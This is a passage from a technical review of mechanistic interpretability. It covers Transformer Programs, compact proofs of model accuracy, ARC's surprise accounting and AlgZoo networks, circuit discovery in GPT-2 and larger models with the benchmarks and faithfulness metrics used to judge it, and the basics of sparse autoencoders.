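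MIPS has trouble with anything much larger. It tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters, and there are 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. It also needs the hidden states to form neat clusters, so it fails if they are noisy or if the network stores a continuous quantity. It solved addition in base 2 but not in any of bases 3 to 7. The networks were also tiny. Sixteen tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and none needed more than 81.

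### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the extraction problem by restricting the network from the start. The components of an ordinary Transformer all write to the same residual stream, where their outputs overlap, but a Transformer Program divides the stream into named variables, each with its own slot. An attention head reads particular variables, uses an explicit rule to choose which positions to attend to, and writes its result to a new slot. An MLP is a lookup table. After training, a script converts the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

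Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a short list. One also did at least as well as a standard Transformer at finding names in news sentences. However, a sorting program of about 300 lines was partly a collection of rules of thumb rather than a sorting method. For example, one attention head attends to a 1 when the program fills early positions and to a 4 when it fills later ones, which is a sensible guess about a sorted list. With longer lists and more symbols, the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard Transformers.

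Friedman and colleagues mainly blamed training, since they could often write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find. Training makes small adjustments, but a program consists of all-or-nothing choices, so they let the network start with blends of the options and gradually forced it to choose. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, October 2026) shows how much accuracy can drop when definite choices replace the blends. At one point in training, a network for adding numbers of up to two digits got 90.5% of its answers right with blended choices, while the program extracted from it at that moment got 14.2% right.

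They also found that accuracy per token had made the programs look better than they were. For example, on the task of ranking symbols by frequency, the best original program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers.

Another program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, had a perfect test score but output six when given seven 4s. Its code showed that it counted to seven correctly, but seven wasn't on its list of possible answers because it had never been an answer in the training data. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts, five retrained networks gave the correct output for all 335,922 possible inputs. This is a success for readable code, since the test had missed the error.

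The ranking programs, each with more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, were harder to explain. Even with the source code, Lee and colleagues did not recover the overall algorithm, though they could trace single errors, such as a correct count that pushed a wrong answer to the top. Automatic checking also scaled poorly. For another counting task, a solver needed about 100 minutes to check the inputs of length seven, and at length eight it had not finished after eight hours.

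Converting ordinary networks may prove more useful. Friedman's programs were modelled on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a Transformer, but in 2023 there was no clear way to convert an arbitrary Transformer into RASP. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found a way to do this for small Transformers. They rewrite the entire network as a long RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part that is sufficient. When a network also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data, the result was often a simple program. That makes sense, because rules of thumb about positions one to seven would fail at position 20. But these were also small networks on algorithmic tasks, which did not have to store facts.

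### Using an explanation to prove something

An explanation can pass every ablation test that someone thought of and still be missing something. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, which is to use the explanation in a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right. Two numbers then grade the explanation:

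- **Tightness:** how close the proven accuracy is to the real one.
- **Length:** how much computing it takes to check the proof.

Someone with no understanding of a network can prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input, but that proof is as long as it could be. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no effort. A good explanation should give a short proof of a high lower bound on accuracy.

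They tried this on a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4. The network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP, and how it works is easy to state: the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, so if the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets a bit over half of the attention, which is usually enough for the network to answer correctly.

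Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and wrote 102 proof strategies. One was brute force. Another, the cubic proof, checks only certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. Because the network's computation splits into separate paths, a network that is right on those inputs must also be right on inputs that mix them. The other 100 strategies rely more heavily on the explanation. For instance, they treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for them. The names of the last four rows below describe these strategies loosely.

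| Proof strategy | Operations needed | Accuracy proven, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with some weights also simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding varying quantities | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified weights, with crude limits on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

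The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. Each further saving in computation lowers the guarantee a lot. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs which used more understanding tended to be shorter. Proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees for networks whose attention more nearly depended on the size of the numbers alone, although the correlation was only moderate. We would hope to see this pattern in a measure of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can grade any explanation of a mechanism, whatever its source.

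### Why small errors become large ones

In these networks, the pattern "attend to larger numbers" is about 620 times as strong as the next-largest pattern in the same weights. Simplifying the weights still ruins some of the proofs, because a proof has to allow for the worst case.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. But whoever writes the proof has to assume that all 100 have the same sign, unless they can show that the terms cancel. That gives a total of 1, which is ten times too pessimistic. If this happens at four successive steps and the factors multiply, the final figure is 10,000 times too pessimistic, which is too loose for the proof to establish anything.

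Several matrices multiply together to produce the attention pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error came out orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying out the matrices fixes this but makes the proof longer again. They suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why the errors stay small, which would make short proofs harder to find for networks with dozens of layers.

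*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later work that obtained meaningful guarantees for modular addition and for related operations on mathematical groups. More detailed explanations again led to better guarantees. But people wrote all those proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to doing the same for larger models. It explores whether a proof could instead be based on a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

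*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates a more modest guarantee. Its algorithms find a circuit that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is useful when that region is the one of interest, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside it.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, funded the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. In June 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argued that the notion of proof is too strict, using the digits of π as a comparison. Nobody can prove that a tenth of them are zeros, but everyone expects it because nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common. ARC wants to treat networks the same way, by assuming that the leftover terms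 are unrelated until someone points out a pattern, and giving a best estimate instead of a guarantee. For the Max-of-K networks, this kind of estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, it may be wrong, and would have to change if someone found more structure.

Without a proof there is no proof length, so ARC needed another way to grade explanations. Its answer is surprise accounting:

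total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. The explanation takes one bit for every yes-or-no fact it relies on. The number of bits remaining depends on how likely the behaviour would be given only the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, for a total of 256 bits of surprise. Knowing that the last gate is an OR gate makes each output less surprising, because an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. The bottom half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the top half, so one of the OR gate's two inputs is always TRUE.

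| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates are arranged | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates are arranged | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row added 15 bits and saved just over 15, so on its own it gave almost no net saving. It gave a worthwhile saving only in combination with the last row.

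The accounting also gives a rule for when to stop. Training selects one network from a huge number of possible ones, and this selection amounts to some number of bits, at most the number the weights take up. If the total surprise is down to the number of bits in the selection, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this full understanding. A lookup table can qualify if the network has memorised facts and nothing shorter accounts for them. This seems right, and it fits the storage experiments' results on facts and procedures.

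The approach resembles an older principle called minimum description length, which favours the theory with the shortest total description, counting both the theory and the data it fails to predict. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build a general framework on that principle in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. The framework measures faithfulness and complexity separately, and searches for ways to rewrite a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. They argue that, under certain conditions, compressing the description this way also makes it easier for people to understand. That would partly answer the worry that short descriptions are unreadable, if those conditions hold in real networks.

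### Ten parameters, 32 parameters, 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and invited others to explain them. ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The possible inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between its two output scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. In four wedges, knowing which of the two weights is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,000. The error rate calculated from that small discrepancy closely matches the measured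 rate. The whole explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 for the first four wedges and 22 for the near-equalities. The parameters themselves would take 320 bits in the usual 32-bit format.

ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. It says it only "more-or-less" understands the next network, which has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would not count as an explanation for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the analysis relies on approximate symmetries instead.

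The next network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into it but does not fully understand it. Five of its 16 neurons have a clear meaning. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others track similar maximums that leave out one recent number or compare with it. These maximums are useful because the second-largest number is the maximum of what remains when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the handmade design. The researchers therefore know a good algorithm for the task and can see parts of it in the trained network, but they can't derive from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3% and not, say, 80%.

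This standard is useful because, like a proof, it shows how much a plausible explanation leaves out, though one could object that it is unreasonable and that most people would be happy with much less. An engineer who knows what the five neurons do already knows something useful. But ARC points out that language models can easily do all the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should presumably be able to explain these networks first.

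### How far this is from a language model

GPT-2 small has nearly 290,000 times as many weights as the network that ARC failed to explain fully. Its larger vocabulary also makes brute force much harder. Brute force on Max-of-K meant running 17 million inputs, but with GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ inputs of only four tokens. The more efficient proofs avoid most of that computation, but they depend on the model having one layer and no MLP. A proof also needs a definition of a correct answer, and for most text there isn't one. It might still be possible to prove something narrower, for instance that a model almost never produces a particular kind of harmful output, if someone can define that output precisely.

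ARC is aiming at something like this. According to Eric's *ARC progress update*, it reorganised its work in 2025 around estimating a network's behaviour better than random sampling can. Sampling is hard to beat for averages, because running a network on many inputs takes little compute and gives a good estimate. But ARC's *Competing with sampling* notes that sampling is an extremely slow way to estimate the rate of catastrophic outputs if they are rare. Someone who could calculate the rate from the weights wouldn't need to observe any such outputs.

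The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports estimates of the average output of MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The estimates were more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of computing amounts, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computing. Such a network has about as many weights as the one that adds modulo 113, but they are random, so the assumption that the leftover terms are unrelated is correct by construction. Training makes weights related to each other, and a useful estimate for a trained network has to account for those relations. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms, also using random networks, with prizes of at least $100,000 in total.

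For trained networks, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests looking for a more structured distribution from which the weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. This distribution would be a compressed description of the network, but it would have to capture the structure that training put into the weights. ARC has not yet managed to do this by hand for a network with 432 parameters.

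## Do circuits made of attention heads and layers still explain behaviour in larger models?

Researchers can't explain a whole language model the way they have explained the network that adds modulo 113, so most pick one behaviour and look for the circuit behind it. The parts of the circuit are usually whole attention heads and MLP layers. Each part may have several functions, but the architecture already defines these parts, so researchers don't have to search for features first.

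The best-known circuit of this kind is in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right name is Mary, the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The paper's main measure was the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

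A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 heads.

### What the 26 heads do

They started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head passes directly to another part of the model. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, so there was no single right answer.

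| Class of head | Where it attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Previous token | From "went" to the first "John" | Copies information about the name one position forward |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Sends the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
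| S-inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Steers the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Copies Mary to the output |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lowers Mary's score |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copies Mary if the name movers are missing |

Separate evidence supports each label. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what the name movers would write if they attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads passed on both John's name and its position in the sentence, and the position had more effect. So some of the information passed between heads is a pointer to a word instead of the word itself.

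When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. They suspect this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them at once made the model fail.

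### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let *M* be the model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference when only the named parts work normally and every other head outputs its average activation on the three-name sentences.

1. **Faithfulness:** *F*(*C*) should be close to *F*(*M*). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
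2. **Completeness:** the two should stay close when the same heads *K* are missing from both, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every choice of *K*. It was small for random choices and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst choices found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
3. **Minimality:** each head should make a difference, at least once some others are gone. Every head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

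The second test is needed because a model may contain two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. One copy alone would be perfectly faithful, so someone who found it would wrongly think the circuit was complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

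The explanation also helped predict errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, an extra sentence about Mary should cause more errors. With that sentence added, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their account didn't cover.

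### Testing edges one by one

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges connect earlier nodes to later ones. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

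1. Start at the output and take one incoming edge.
2. Replace what passes along it with its value from a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Do the same for the other edges, then move back to earlier nodes.

One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. It tended to miss the negative name movers, since removing a part that hurts performance can look harmless or even helpful. On two tiny networks with known algorithms, it did badly when the replacement values came from other prompts, but found the circuit perfectly when they were zeros. After ACDC finishes, a person still has to work out what the remaining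 parts do.

### Estimating every effect at once

Each of these tests requires another run of the model, so testing every neuron activation separately is impractical in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the runs with an estimate. If an activation is *a* on the original prompt and *a*′ on the other one, then

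estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*L*/∂*a*

where *L* is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, and ∂*L*/∂*a* is its gradient, the rate at which *L* changes as *a* changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect of patching it is 0.3. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for all activations together. So two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every part of the model.

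Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and kept those with the largest estimates. Overall, this matched the circuits people had found by hand better than ACDC did. That is surprising because, on a small model they checked, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about double the true effects. Apparently a rough estimate is often good enough to separate the important edges from the rest.

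The errors arise because the formula assumes a straight line. Suppose moving an activation by *d* really changes *L* by *d* − *d*²/2. The gradient at the start is 1, so for *d* = 1 the estimate is 1, while the true effect is 0.5. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which this hides important parts:

- An attention weight may be so close to 0 or 1 that small changes barely move it. The gradient is then almost zero, even if the full change would move the weight a lot. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the estimate only for later steps.
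- A part may have a positive effect by one route and a negative effect by another. If the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the total look like nothing. They fix this by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time.

They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then patching the highest-ranked parts for real.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding a term for curvature. In the example above, this term is −0.5, which makes the answer exact. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, so the correction must account for the rest of the network, which requires an extra backward pass. For large changes, they split the path from *a* to *a*′ into several steps.

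They tested this on models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1 8B, the average error on the indirect object task fell from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On factual recall it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. A factual recall circuit based on these estimates would therefore be unreliable, at least without exact checks. Kimi K3 is about 300 times larger than the largest model they tested.

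### Benchmark scores up to 8 billion parameters

For years, each new method came with its own tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It measures faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. Its score is the area between the curve of *f* and the line at 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Random circuits score around 0.7. The table lists the best score that any of the tested methods achieved.

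| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | – | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| School science, easy | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| School science, hard | – | – | – | 0.18 |

On the indirect object task, circuits in Llama-3.1 8B score as well as those in GPT-2 small, which is about 70 times smaller, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent finding a faithful circuit. On the multiple-choice tasks, scores get worse with size, but there are only two or three models to compare. Scores differ more clearly by type of task, though the table includes no task harder than a school exam.

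However, the measure barely penalises methods that fail only on small circuits. It gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with under 5% of the edges account for only about a twentieth of the area. A method whose circuits were useless at 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would score about 0.015. If we count edges as Conmy and colleagues did for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million of them, and 1% is 16,000. A person can study a circuit of 68 edges, but one with 16,000 is far too large to serve as an explanation, even if it is faithful.

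The method with the best average score replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the two prompts. Exact patching of each edge doesn't always score best. On the indirect object task in Qwen it scored 0.49, while the best approximation scored 0.01 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that, because exact patching is slow, they may have used too few examples. The effect of removing edges one at a time also doesn't always predict the effect of removing many together.

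*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team improved results by averaging the scores of several methods. Another did so by resampling the prompts and dropping any edge that helped on some samples and hurt on others. The gains were mostly small and uneven. The second team's method scored 0.01 on indirect objects in Llama-3.1 8B but 0.45 on multiple choice.

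A faster approach uses no interventions. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record a model's activations and use regression to find the few earlier parts that best predict each later part. On 17 tasks in small Transformers whose true circuits are known, their circuits had an average of 3.16 wrong or missing edges. The best attribution method averaged 2.98 but took three times as long. Regression finds correlations, however, and Yin and colleagues warn against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects. They also applied the method to Gemma-2 9B, but only to select relevant features in a single layer. The circuit they traced through several layers was in GPT-2 small and consisted of learned features instead of heads.

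### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They examined how it gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to naming its letter, and investigated what the attention heads represent as well as which ones matter. They could not have studied this in a smaller version, because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla got only 26% of questions right when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model got 68%.

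Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP directly raises the correct letter's score by adding to the residual stream. Of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the activations of those 45 from one question into a second was enough to switch most answers to the first question's letter.

The most interesting heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Heads in earlier layers supply the information about which answer is right by attending to its text. The study did not examine how the model determines the right answer.

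The next question was how a correct letter head picks its letter. Attention depends on how well a vector at the current position, the query, matches a vector at each earlier position, the key. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads any worse at ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode a place in a list, such as "second item". To check, they changed the prompts and tested whether the compressed heads still worked:

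- New separators between the answers, or a missing introduction, made no real difference.
- With random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model itself did badly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute at all.

So the description "second item" is partly right, but the heads also respond specifically to the letters A to D. The search methods worked on a model nearly 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation of what they found held for the usual format and only partly for other formats.

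It isn't clear that model size causes this. The account of GPT-2 small also had problems when the prompts changed, as the second "Mary" showed. Both studies used a narrow set of prompts to make the circuit easier to find, which limits how much behaviour the explanation covers in a model of any size.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that similar circuits turn up in different networks. Tigges and colleagues tested this for language models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They followed circuits for simple tasks, including the indirect object task, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes developed abilities, and the types of head behind them, after similar amounts of training. Individual heads sometimes changed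 roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and often recurred in larger models.

This means that an explanation like "some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one" may carry over to a new model, though a list of head numbers won't. But all Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes similar results more likely. The tasks also had to be ones that small models can do, so the study doesn't cover abilities like Chinchilla's, which only the large version has. Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. Again only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of them didn't attend to the names at all.

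### Scores that depend on the ablation

All these faithfulness scores depend on what the researcher substitutes for the removed parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested published circuits while varying details of the ablation, such as whether they removed whole nodes or single edges, and whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from another prompt. Seemingly minor changes had large effects on the scores. They concluded that a score partly reflects the researchers' choices, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

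The test of the indirect object circuit replaces activations outside the circuit with averages over sentences with the same grammar. These averages still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If the replacements were zeros, the circuit would also have to determine that a name comes next, and its 26 heads might not be enough.

The benchmark results also show this dependence. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used activations from other prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, since the benchmark also uses activations from other prompts to test circuits.

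One reply is to treat the ablation as part of the claim. "These heads choose between the two names, given that a name comes next" is a precise, testable claim. Mueller and colleagues do something like this by fixing the replacement prompts for everyone. This makes methods comparable, but it doesn't show that those prompts are the right ones for understanding the model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

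In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a behaviour has only one valid explanation. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations could fit a single circuit equally well.

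GPT-2 small has a milder version of the problem, where Wang and colleagues reported two circuits of different sizes that were both faithful. Zhang and Wang also cite more recent work by Méloux and colleagues, which found that circuits from an attribution method change with the prompts and settings. A language model may still have less freedom than a tiny network with one job, because it uses the same parts for many tasks.

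Stricter tests rule out some of the rival explanations. The completeness test can expose a circuit that leaves out a duplicate mechanism, and dropping edges with inconsistent effects removes some edges that were included by chance. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This seems reasonable for fixing a particular error, but it is less reassuring when checking a model for hidden behaviour, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested prompt may give different ones on an important prompt that nobody tested.

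### Mappings that can fit anything

Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the model. Adding 17 and 25, for instance, involves carrying a 1. The researchers train a mapping that picks out the part of the model's activations that supposedly holds the carried digit, then replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the model now answers 32 instead of 42, the mapping has passed one test.

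Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this method has a serious weakness. If the mapping can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, with a flexible enough mapping, language models with random weights passed every test for an algorithm that solves the indirect object task, which such models can't do.

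The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, which pick out directions in activation space. A test restricted in this way can fail, so passing it is informative. When Mueller and colleagues used a linear mapping to look for the carried digit in Llama-3.1 8B, the model gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time, even at the best layer. But the restriction assumes that models store their variables as directions, and how models store them is what researchers are trying to find out.

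This dispute affects how to interpret the newest scores. In the competition Arad and colleagues describe, nonlinear mappings significantly raised scores for finding variables. The gains may come from variables that linear mappings can't detect, or from the nonlinear mappings doing some of the computation themselves. Training the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights would help distinguish these explanations, since a high score there could only come from the mapping.

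## How do sparse autoencoders find features, and how far have they been scaled?

A single attention head or neuron often does several unrelated things. If superposition is the reason, researchers have to recover the overlapping directions in which the model stores its features. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations using only a few active latents from a large dictionary. Each latent is a candidate feature. Researchers disagree about whether latents are the units the model itself uses, but they have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4.

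### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The input to a sparse autoencoder is an activation vector *x*, such as the residual stream at one token halfway through a model. The autoencoder has *F* latents, usually many more than *x* has dimensions, and works in two steps.

1. The encoder calculates how active each latent is: *fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*). Here *eᵢ* is a vector of weights and *bᵢ* a bias. The latent stays at zero unless *x* points far enough along *eᵢ*.
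2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction *dᵢ* by its activation and adds everything up: *x*′ = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f_F d_F*, where *c* is a constant vector.

Training adjusts all these weights on billions of activation vectors to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

|*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f_F*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' activations, so using a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. The concepts that the latents should represent are not specified in advance.

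More powerful methods than sparse autoencoders exist for finding features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself can't access. The autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

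### One vector and three latents

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three latents, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). We leave out the constant and set λ to 1.

| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

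The first two rows both give perfect reconstructions, but the penalty makes the loss lower for the explanation that uses one latent than for the one that uses two. If a single feature did produce this vector, the explanation with the lower loss is the correct one. The third row has an even lower loss despite its worse reconstruction, because of shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty pushes activations below their true values.

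It is also hard for the encoder to compute the right activations. Suppose its weights for each latent are the same as the latent's direction. With no biases, A, B and C get activations of 3, 4 and 5, because all three directions overlap with the vector, and the decoder returns (6, 8), which is twice the correct length. A bias of −4 on each latent sets A and B to 0 but also reduces C to 1. Multiplying the weights by five and using a bias of −20 brings C back to 5, but this gives the right activation at only one strength of C. On the vector (3.6, 4.8), C should be 6 but is 10.

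### TopK and JumpReLU

Two later designs deal with this by separating the choice of active latents from the estimate of how active they are.

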